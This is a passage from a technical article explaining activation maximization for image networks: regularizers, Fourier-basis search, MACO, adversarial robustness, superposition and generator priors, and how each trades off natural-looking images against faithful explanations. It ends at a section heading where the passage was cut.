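# Natural-Looking and Faithful Explanations in Activation Maximization

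## Activation maximization and the meanings of natural-looking and faithful

Activation maximization is a way to find what one part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, keeps the network's learned parameters fixed, and searches for an input that makes the part respond as strongly as possible. Most of the work concerns image networks, where the result is a picture. When such a picture is shown to people as an explanation, it is called a feature visualization.

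*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea behind activation maximization to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. With an artificial network, a computer can calculate how every pixel affects the response, so nobody has to try pictures one at a time. But an unconstrained search usually produces an image that looks like static. Researchers therefore constrain the search, and each constraint raises the question of whether the clearer picture still describes the network.

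### Units, activations and gradient ascent

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. For an image, the first numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The layer after that does the same with the results.

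The unit, or part of the network under study, can be a single neuron, a channel (one small pattern detector applied at every position in the image), or an output score, such as a classifier's score for "bell pepper". *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal values with only a few features active at a time. In every case, the unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

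Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search. They considered simply collecting the real images that activate a unit most, but then someone has to work out what those images have in common and which parts of them matter. So they treated the input itself as the thing to adjust:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the unit's activation, and ρ fixes the overall size of the input. Without that limit, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer neuron with two input pixels, weights 3 and 4, and no bias has activation 3x₁ + 4x₂, which grows without bound as the pixels get brighter. If the input's size is fixed at 1, the activation reaches its maximum of 5 at (0.6, 0.8), which is the neuron's weights scaled down to that size.

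Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the activation would rise if that pixel grew slightly brighter. The search moves every pixel a small step (of size ε) in the direction that helps, then recalculates:

x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The calculation is much the same as in training, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues began with random pixels, took a step, rescaled the image to the average size of images in the dataset, and repeated until the activation barely rose. They did this from nine random starting points per unit. On handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on one pattern, and they suspected that the method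 had worked earlier only because the data were simple.

### Why the free search ends in noise

The results were stranger for large networks trained on photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show an image found by maximizing a classifier's "bell pepper" score. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning that neighbouring pixels differ sharply all over the image.

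Part of the cause is how image networks shrink their input. Many use a convolution with stride 2, which moves a small grid of weights across the image two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 grid with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is +1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth. Starting from a flat grey image, gradient ascent would brighten the three and darken the fourth at every step, until a regular grid pattern covered the image.

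In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. High frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise does not reflect what the network learned.

Some of the noise correctly reflects what an ordinary network responds to, so filtering it all out loses information. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with either standard training or adversarial training, in which the network must give the right answer even after the most damaging small change to each image. They then maximized units near the output with no regularizer. The standard network gave patterns that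 people could make little of, while the adversarially trained one gave recognizable objects and textures. The architecture was the same, so the difference has to come from the weights. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) similarly note that networks can make good use of fine patterns that people do not recognize.

### The regularized objective and its spectrum

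The usual remedy adds a second term to the search:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

The regularizer R is large for inputs the researcher considers undesirable, and λ sets its weight. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes feature visualization this way, with R pushing the result towards natural-looking images. *SALVE* subtracts two penalties, one on very large pixel values and one on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some regularizers are not written as formulas; for example, a program may blur the image slightly at every step.

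Setting λ to zero gives the search without R. Raising λ increases R's influence, and if total variation were all that counted, the best image for every unit in every network would be a uniform blank. Useful settings lie between these extremes and produce a compromise, so readers can't tell from the image alone which details raised the activation and which are there only because of R.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places the available methods on a spectrum by how strongly they steer the search. The spectrum starts with no regularization. Next come frequency penalties, which discourage sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and transformation robustness, which requires the image to still produce a high activation when shifted, turned or rescaled. Learned priors, which are models of what real data look like, steer the search more strongly. At the far end,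 the search selects real images from a dataset instead of generating new ones.

They write that weak regularization "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use", since the network may never receive such an input outside the experiment. Strong regularization gives realistic examples but lets the misleading correlations in. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, which cannot show on its own whether the grass affects the unit's activation. They argue that grass in a synthesized image is better evidence that it does. That seems right for a weakly regularized search, but it is less certain when a model trained on photographs generates the image, since that model may have learned to put grass under lawn mowers regardless of the unit.

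Natural-looking means resembling the real data a person would recognize. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure this by treating an explanation as a distribution of images, q, and comparing it with the distribution of natural images, p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q, and a smaller value means a more natural explanation. The formula does not involve the network, so a set of images can score perfectly and explain nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the images to activate the unit strongly, which they call faithfulness, and observe that the two goals often conflict.

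### Four senses of faithful

Researchers have meant at least four things by a faithful visualization, one of which is strong activation. A picture can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

The first is *drive*, which means that the input makes the unit respond strongly. Drive is the easiest to check, because it takes a single run of the network, and it is what the search maximizes directly. It is also the weakest claim. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that predicts brain responses. An optimized image activated the model's version of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns against concluding that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The optimizer had found an input that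 activated the same internal directions more strongly than photographs can.

A visualization is faithful in the sense of *prediction* if it helps a person predict how the unit will respond to inputs they have not seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that strongly activate a unit, asked which of two new photographs would also activate it, and scored the answers against the network's actual activations.

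*Processing* concerns the route an input takes through the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that a picture meant to explain how a network handles photographs of cats should activate roughly the same units at each stage as those photographs do. Two inputs can produce the same final score by quite different routes, in which case one is poor evidence of how the network handles the other.

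The last requirement is *origin*, meaning that what the picture shows should come from the network and not from the prior. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty with regularization, because once a researcher has built in a notion of what looks good, it is hard to separate the network's contribution from the prior's. Researchers can test for origin, at least roughly. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network partly on photographs cut into quarters and stitched back together in random order, then visualized it with a generator that had learned from ordinary photographs. The resulting pictures also looked cut up, so their overall layout cannot have come from the generator alone, though the test shows less about small details.

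An explanation can be natural-looking or faithful without being both. Suppose a unit in a photo classifier detects dog faces but also responds to fur texture on any object. A photograph of a dog's face gives an activation of 10, a fur rug gives 8, and a bicycle gives 0.

A free search finds a speckled pattern with an activation of 40. It beats every photograph on drive, and it also does well on origin because no prior influenced it. But nobody could tell from the pattern that rugs activate the unit. If the pattern reaches 40 through earlier units that barely respond to either dogs or rugs, it also fails on processing.

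Suppose a generative prior now guides the search, which returns a natural-looking spaniel with a red collar at an activation of 15. If the network processes this image much as it processes a real dog photograph, the image meets the processing criterion. A person who sees it will correctly predict that other dogs activate the unit, but will wrongly predict that the rug does not. If painting out the collar leaves the activation at 15, the collar came from the generator, so that part of the image fails on origin even though the face is right.

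Two plain photographs, one of a dog and one of the rug, produce activations of only 10 and 8, far below the other images, but they may well be the best images for prediction.

Olah and colleagues describe a real case of this in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The optimized image for one unit seems to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, so they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The real images that activated it included a spoon of about the right colour and texture.

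### Plausibility, and what an auditor needs

None of the four senses covers whether an explanation convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies directly here. A natural-looking picture can also be implausible, since a sharp photograph of a teapot would convince nobody as an explanation of a dog unit. The spaniel is both natural-looking and plausible, which makes it easy to miss that it gives no information about rugs.

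Jacovi and Goldberg describe a worst case in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but wrong explanation. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation, and people who don't know can judge only how persuasive it is. An improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

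This also affects prediction tests. Scoring people on how well they predict the unit's real activations is much better than asking whether they like the picture, but the choice of test images matters. If every question compares a dog with a bicycle, people shown the spaniel picture can answer them all correctly. Only a question that includes a rug would reveal the difference between what the picture shows and what the unit responds to.

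Researchers sometimes openly favor plausibility. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the highest-quality images, because their goal was to produce interpretable images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

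Faithfulness is harder to pursue because nobody can observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be perfectly faithful and called instead for judging faithfulness by degree, by whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and particular inputs.

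Plausibility is almost useless as evidence to an auditor, someone checking a network that another party may have built, because the purpose of an audit is to find where the network departs from what people expect. A plausible picture of the dog unit would look the same whether or not the unit also fired for rugs, so seeing it should not change the auditor's mind about whether the unit does. Geirhos and colleagues add that a company might want to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualizations.

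The sense of "faithful" an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is worried about. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier will behave on customers' photographs most needs an explanation that predicts that behavior. If the concern is sabotage, the auditor should keep the speckled image with its activation of 40, because an attacker could feed the network that exact image.

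## Frequency penalties and transformation robustness

The simplest methods for reducing noise do not use a trained model of what photographs look like. They are based on the rules of thumb that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and that shifting a photograph slightly does not change what it shows. Programs typically apply several of these methods at once, which makes it hard to tell how each one affected the result.

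### Total variation and blurring

If x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, one common form of total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, is

TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| )

The search then maximizes a(x) − λTV(x), so each step trades off activation against smoothness. *SALVE* uses a similar penalty, which squares the two differences at each pixel, adds them and takes the square root. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) handled the two goals separately, taking one step to raise the activation and then spending 100 iterations looking for a smoother image close to the result.

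A cruder method is to blur the image after each step, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The image can be written as a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength z(ω) of the wave with frequency ω. A blur multiplies each z(ω) by a factor g(ω), which is close to 1 for low frequencies and close to 0 for high ones. A gradient descent step of size ε on the penalty ½ Σ c(ω)|z(ω)|² multiplies each z(ω) by 1 − εc(ω), so it is identical to the blur when c(ω) = (1 − g(ω))/ε. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring in this way, and warns that both blurring and total variation discourage real edges along with noise.

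They do not treat edges equally, though. Take a row of eight pixels, each either dark (0) or light (1):

- Edge: 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
- Stripes: 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1

Suppose a blur gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The middle of a sharp edge changes from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, ¼, ¾, 1. The same blur erases stripes that alternate between 0 and 1 in one step, since every pixel away from the ends becomes ½. Total variation is 1 for both the sharp edge and the soft one (¼ + ½ + ¼), so a total variation penalty doesn't push the search to soften the edge. This fits what Nguyen and colleagues saw in practice, where blurring washed out sharp edges and a total variation penalty kept them. They found that blurring worked just as well if they combined it with random shifts and shrank the blur as the search went on.

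Total variation is much harder on the stripes, which change value seven times and so have a total variation of 7. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for the edge and 5 for the stripes. The penalized scores are:

| Penalty weight λ | Edge (1 − λ) | Stripes (5 − 7λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

The stripes score higher at a weight of 0.5, but the edge scores higher at a weight of 1. A researcher using a weight of 1 would present the edge as what the unit detects, although the unit responds five times as strongly to stripes. The switch happens at λ = 2/3, which depends on the two images as well as on the unit. If a blank row gives an activation of 0, it ties with the edge at λ = 1 and scores higher than both patterns at any higher weight. Running the search at several weights and reporting the activation without the penalty each time would reveal the switch.

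### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

Transformation robustness replaces the activation in the objective with its average over all the random transformations τ that the researcher allows:

x* = arg max E[ a(τ(x)) ]

The program estimates this average by random sampling. At each step, it applies one random transformation, or a small batch of them, to the current image, runs the network, and traces the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. Over many steps, the random draws average out. To apply random shifts, called jitter, Nguyen and colleagues used a canvas of 272 × 272 pixels and fed the network a random 227 × 227 window of it at each step.

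*Feature Visualization* gives the recipe behind most of its pictures. At every step, the program:

1. pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the border;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescales it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
5. shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding.

The search ran for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. It used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each variable's step size based on the typical size of its recent gradients.

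These transformations can hide a pattern as completely as a frequency penalty can, even though a dog that moves by a few pixels is still a dog. In the eight-pixel example, suppose the unit's response to stripes changes sign when they move by one pixel, so that 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 gives −5. (A unit with positive weights on even pixels and negative weights on odd ones behaves roughly like this.) Suppose the edge still gives 1 after the shift. If half of the random draws move the image by one pixel, the stripes average 0 and the edge averages 1. The edge now scores higher even without a frequency penalty, and the average doesn't show that the unshifted stripes give 5.

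For a unit that only computes a weighted sum, jitter has the same effect as blurring, because the unit's average response to the shifted images equals its response to the average of those images, which is a blurred picture. Many real units also set negative totals to zero. Such a unit would give 5 and 0 for the two positions, so the stripes would average 2.5 and survive. How much jitter hides therefore depends on how the unit responds, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

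### Searching in a Fourier basis

Another remedy leaves the objective alone and changes how the search moves. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of waves:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z holds one adjustable number per wave, w is a fixed list of scaling factors that are larger for slow waves, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. *Feature Visualization* chooses the factors so that, in natural images, every wave has equal energy after rescaling. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program measures these correlations in the training set and adjusts combinations of colours that vary independently, called a "decorrelated" basis.

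Changing z(ω) by some amount changes the image by w(ω) times that amount, and the gradient for z(ω) also carries a factor of w(ω). So under plain gradient ascent, each wave in the image changes at a rate proportional to w(ω)². If w is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a rapid one, the rapid one grows 100 times more slowly for the same image gradient. Adam evens out gradient sizes, so with Adam the difference would be closer to tenfold.

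This is preconditioning, changing the coordinates of an optimization problem to make it easier to solve. As long as no factor in w is zero, the search can still reach every image, and every image has the same score as before. The stripes still score 5 and the edge still scores 1, so the best image doesn't change. A total variation penalty, by contrast, changes the scores themselves.

Preconditioning can still change the final image. A network's activation has many local maxima, images that no small change can improve, and changing coordinates can lead the search to a different one. The search may also stop before high-frequency patterns have grown. *Feature Visualization* calls it unclear whether preconditioning is really a regularizer and gives evidence both ways. The activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was only slow. But with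 all other regularizers off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Because the same search might show an edge after 200 steps and stripes after 200,000, the number of steps matters as much as any penalty weight when interpreting the final image.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar effect by building the image from layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224. They enlarge all the layers to full size, add them up and squeeze the total into the allowed brightness range. They call this a prior, but the finest layer alone could draw any image, so this method too changes the path of the optimization without excluding any image. They applied it to CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text, and added random shifts of up to 56 pixels and random pixel noise. Optimizing the pixels directly produced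 noise. The full method produced recognizable volcanoes and winter streets, whose high frequencies faded at about the rate found in photographs. Shifts and pixel noise without the layers produced some structure but no coherent scene.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique, arguing that unconstrained images exploit quirks of one model and so transfer poorly to others. This is a good reason to use it when looking for content that many networks share, but not when auditing a model, since the auditor may be looking for exactly those quirks.

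### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier method failed on newer networks, no matter how many transformations they added. They used it to visualize every class of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and averaged the results. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Images from older networks such as VGG and LeNet did not have this excess.

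Their method, MACO, splits each wave into a magnitude r, which is how strong the wave is, and a phase φ, which is where its crests fall. It fixes every magnitude at the average for natural images and searches only over phases:

φ* = arg max E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) ], with r = the average of |F(x)| over natural images

Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes, r, and optimize only the phases, because people recognize objects mainly from phase. The program computes r once from a set of photographs such as ImageNet. At each of 256 steps, it builds an image from r and the current phases, adds a little random noise, zooms in on a random crop covering about a quarter of the image, and adjusts the phases to raise the activation. The method has no penalty weight to tune and half as many numbers to optimize as the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues report that its images look more natural than the Fourier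 method's and that people who saw them made better predictions.

Every image that the formula can produce has the same roughness, measured as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels (treating opposite borders as joined), because that sum depends only on the magnitudes. The search can change where the fine detail goes but not how much there is. In the eight-pixel row, all of the variation in the stripes belongs to the most rapid wave, where photographs have little energy, so MACO could not produce the stripes however many steps it ran.

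Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, including one that reveals a false cue the network relies on, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. They are less convincing when they call frequency penalties and transformations faithful because these "only depend on the model under study". In the table above, the winner changes across rows even though the unit stays the same, so the result doesn't depend only on the model.

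### Is the noise an artefact?

All of these methods suppress high frequencies. Whether that costs anything depends on where the high frequencies come from, and researchers disagree.

*Feature Visualization* suggests that the high frequencies may come from strided convolutions and pooling in the network's architecture, but notes that the causes are not fully clear. Muzellec and colleagues found a jump in high frequencies at each max-pooling operation, even in an untrained network. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients had clearly less high-frequency power. They separately tested whether the high frequencies matter to the output. A gradient predicts how the output will change after a small change to the input, so they compared the predictions of full gradients with those of gradients whose high frequencies had been removed. The filtered gradients predicted the change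 almost as well as the full ones, and much better than shuffled gradients or random noise.

That is decent evidence that much of the noise is uninformative about how a network handles small changes to an ordinary photograph. But activation maximization follows the gradient for thousands of steps, so the effect of a component that hardly matters for one small change can accumulate.

The architectural account also explains why jitter works so well. In the earlier example, a 2 × 2 grid of weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time. If light pixels count as +1 and dark ones as −1, each block of the noise pattern contributes 4 to the output when the pattern lines up with the grid, and 0 after a shift of one pixel in any direction. A plain bright image contributes 2 per block at every alignment. Averaged over the four possible alignments, the pattern scores 1 per block and the plain image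 2, so jitter removes the pattern.

Even here, "artefact" needs care, because the aligned pattern does give the higher output. According to the architectural account, the network did not learn this pattern, which is unlikely to appear in a photograph. Pooling can't fully explain the surplus that Fel and colleagues saw in the transformer, since VGG uses max-pooling and its visualizations lacked that surplus.

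Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change to the image. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that are not robust and that people cannot see, and that classifiers learn these features because they improve accuracy.

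To test this, they altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, say a dog to "cat". They relabelled the images with the new classes, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a fresh classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. When they picked the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

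With random classes, a little visible information might still leak into the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also ran a version that changed every class into one fixed other class, so that anything visible indicated the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%, far above chance, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the classes. The researchers conclude that explanation methods with built-in priors "hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". On this view, there may be no readable and faithful picture of an ordinary network, and getting one requires changing the training.

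Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features are useful in only one setting. They built datasets containing only the invisible features and trained networks on them in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have had with the raw images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images without labels, kept about 14%. With datasets of robust features, both kept more than 85%. Li and colleagues compare the invisible features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that happens to trigger the right label.

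This is a good argument about what we can learn about the world from the features, but it matters less for explaining a network. A classifier trained with labels does use the shortcut, and an auditor would want to know about it for the same reason they would want to know about a backdoor.

The two accounts are compatible, and Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples can have other causes. The untrained network shows that architecture alone produces some noise, and the relabelling experiment shows that trained classifiers use some patterns people can't read. None of these experiments measures how much of the noise in a single visualization comes from each source. The relabelling experiment also concerns small changes to photographs and a classifier's final answer, so it is only indirect evidence about a search that starts from static and targets a hidden unit.

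### Adversarially trained networks

If unreadable features are part of the problem, a network that cannot rely on them should give cleaner pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found this in 2019 with adversarially trained networks, which gave recognizable images without any regularizer. The result is more persuasive because searches from different starting images led to the same concept for a given unit, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Jitter and rotation improved the pictures from ordinary networks, but these were still much worse than those from adversarially trained networks.

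They also tried to alter one photograph so that its activations in the layer just before the output matched those of another. In an ordinary network, they could do this while barely changing the photograph, so two images that look nothing alike could give the output layer nearly the same input. In the adversarially trained network, they could match the activations only by changing the photograph a lot, and the result then resembled the second photograph.

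A clean picture of an adversarially trained network explains only that network. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on what the network learns, so the prior is in the weights rather than in the search for an image. This is an improvement in that the picture no longer mixes the network's contribution with the regularizer's, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to check an ordinary network that someone else has already trained.

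In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) attribute the effect to how a network responds to unrealistic changes. If changes that make an image unrealistic affect the output less than changes that keep it realistic, the gradient must point mostly along realistic directions. They confirmed this pattern for adversarial training and two other ways of making networks robust. They also found that more robustness is not always better, identifying weak, well-matched and excessive levels that differ in accuracy and in how natural the gradients look.

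Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a third explanation of the noise. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one slightly activates others. This spillover is usually small, but it can add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker increases each of them by 0.2, together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's activation. The resulting input combines 100 unrelated patterns, so it would look like noise.

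They tested the idea on small artificial networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had fewer overlapping features. If this account is right, noise in a visualization shows real interference from other features, rather than a quirk of pooling or a feature that the unit represents. An attacker could then exploit that interference, and a regularized picture would leave it out.

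Fort and Whitaker produced recognizable images from CLIP networks even though those networks had no adversarial training. They point out that noise and natural images can both match the same target, and that the choice of coordinates determines which one the search finds. So an unreadable result does not prove that a network lacks readable features, and a network that yields a readable image may still respond to the noise.

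### Channels and sparse autoencoder features in Stable Diffusion

Most of these techniques come from work on image classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied them to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. The model works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The paper compared the raw channels of one layer with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

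They tuned the search for each kind of unit by trying different settings and keeping whichever gave the better-looking pictures. The two kinds ended up with different regularizers:

| Setting | Raw channels | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation weight | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moment penalty weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Range penalty weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slowing of high frequencies in the gradient | on | on |
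| Small shifts, rotations and rescaling | on | on |

The range penalty discourages compressed values beyond ±3, which the decoder has rarely seen. The moment penalty keeps the average of the compressed values near 0 and their spread near 1. Extra smoothing improved the pictures of raw channels but spoiled those of sparse autoencoder features.

Raw channels mostly gave muddled images, such as a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers, while many sparse autoencoder features gave clear images of subjects such as roses, cables and human figures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to the sparse autoencoder. This is plausible because the photographs and paintings that activated its features were also more uniform. But the final settings differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the autoencoder's effect.

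The optimized images also activated the units well above their normal ranges. One raw channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and another reached 11.7, against 2.5 to 3.5. The paper interprets this as a sign that the search had found adversarial images. Yet when a sparse autoencoder feature reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, the paper treats the high activation as evidence in favour of the image. All three activations are roughly three times the usual maximum, and the cases differ only in that the last image made sense to the people looking at it.

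The starting point also mattered. When the search began from random noise, it ended in noise for every unit in the tuning tests, despite the regularizers. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore started the search from an image that Stable Diffusion generated while they artificially boosted the unit. For the feature that reached 10.6, probably not much of the final picture was already in the starting images, which showed vague grey-beige strokes. The optimized images showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, across different random seeds. For one setting of the human-figure feature, however, the final images were plain and looked much like the starting ones.

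Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated the pictures only by eye, comparing them with dataset examples, because the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. One feature showed a muddy texture under weak regularization and a clean, cable-like structure under stronger regularization. They argue that the stronger setting helped the search escape a poor local maximum, and the dataset examples did contain similar structures. But repeatedly adjusting the settings until a picture matched the examples would produce the same result. The diagonal strokes are more interesting because the examples for that feature had no object in common and their shared diagonal was easy to miss. If the feature responds to that diagonal, new images composed along it should activate the feature more than their mirror images do.

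## Generative priors and real dataset examples

Frequency penalties and random shifts favour smooth, stable images, but they contain no information about dogs, padlocks or bees. A generative prior is a model trained on photographs, so it has this information and can produce much more natural-looking images. But it can also add whatever usually appears next to a dog. Showing people real photographs avoids such invented details, although the photographs have backgrounds too.

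### Searching the codes of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen and colleagues, who tested their generator on a network trained with cut-up photographs, search over codes instead of pixels:

y* = arg max [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here y is the code, G(y) is the image the generator produces from it, and λ is a weight of 0.005. At each step, the program computes the gradient with respect to the pixels of the generated image, as in an ordinary search, then backpropagates it through the generator to find how each number in the code should change. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

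The generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from the values they produce in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Training rewarded the generator for matching the original pixels, for producing similar values inside CaffeNet, and for making images that a second network, which was learning to tell real images from generated ones, would classify as real. The search also keeps each number in the generator's input code within a range based on the values that real photographs produce, which improved the images substantially.

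A generative prior can add features that the unit does not respond to and hide features that it does. Suppose the code is a single number, and raising it by 1 increases both dog face and red collar by 1, because the two always appeared together in the training photographs. The generator cannot draw speckle. For each increase of 1 in a feature, the unit's activation rises by 10 for face, 0 for collar and 40 for speckle. Raising the code increases the activation, so the search raises it, which adds a collar along with the face. Speckle never appears, although the unit responds to it four times as strongly as to face. A real code has thousands of numbers, so the generator may be able to draw a dog without a collar. But the collar does not affect the activation, so whether it appears depends on what the generator tends to draw.

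Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their images reflect what the unit responds to or the prior. Besides the network trained on cut-up photographs, they trained one on photographs with swapped colour channels and another on blurred photographs. The same generator, which was trained on neither kind, produced images with the wrong colours for the swapped-channel network and washed-out details for the blurred one.

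They also investigated why images for some classes showed only part of an object, or showed it off to one side. Only 2% of the "school bus" training photographs showed a bus in a standard full view. When they moved those photographs into a class of their own and trained a new network, the images for the new class showed a whole bus with wheels and windows. This is good evidence that the framing came from the network rather than the generator. It is weaker evidence that accessories like the collar did too, because a generator that can draw half a bus may still add a collar to most dogs.

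In a network trained to classify scenes, real images suggested that a hidden unit responded to television screens. The generated images also contained people on television, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to them too. But a generator trained on photographs might put people on screens even if the unit doesn't respond to them. Comparing the unit's activation for screens with and without people would show whether it does.

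The generator also limits what the images can show. It drew human and animal faces poorly, even for hidden units that seemed to respond to faces. The images were best when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, although all three networks were trained on the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits some architectures better than others, or that gradients weaken as they pass through deeper networks. In either case, an unclear image of a ResNet unit is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to a clear feature.

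### The Plug and Play update

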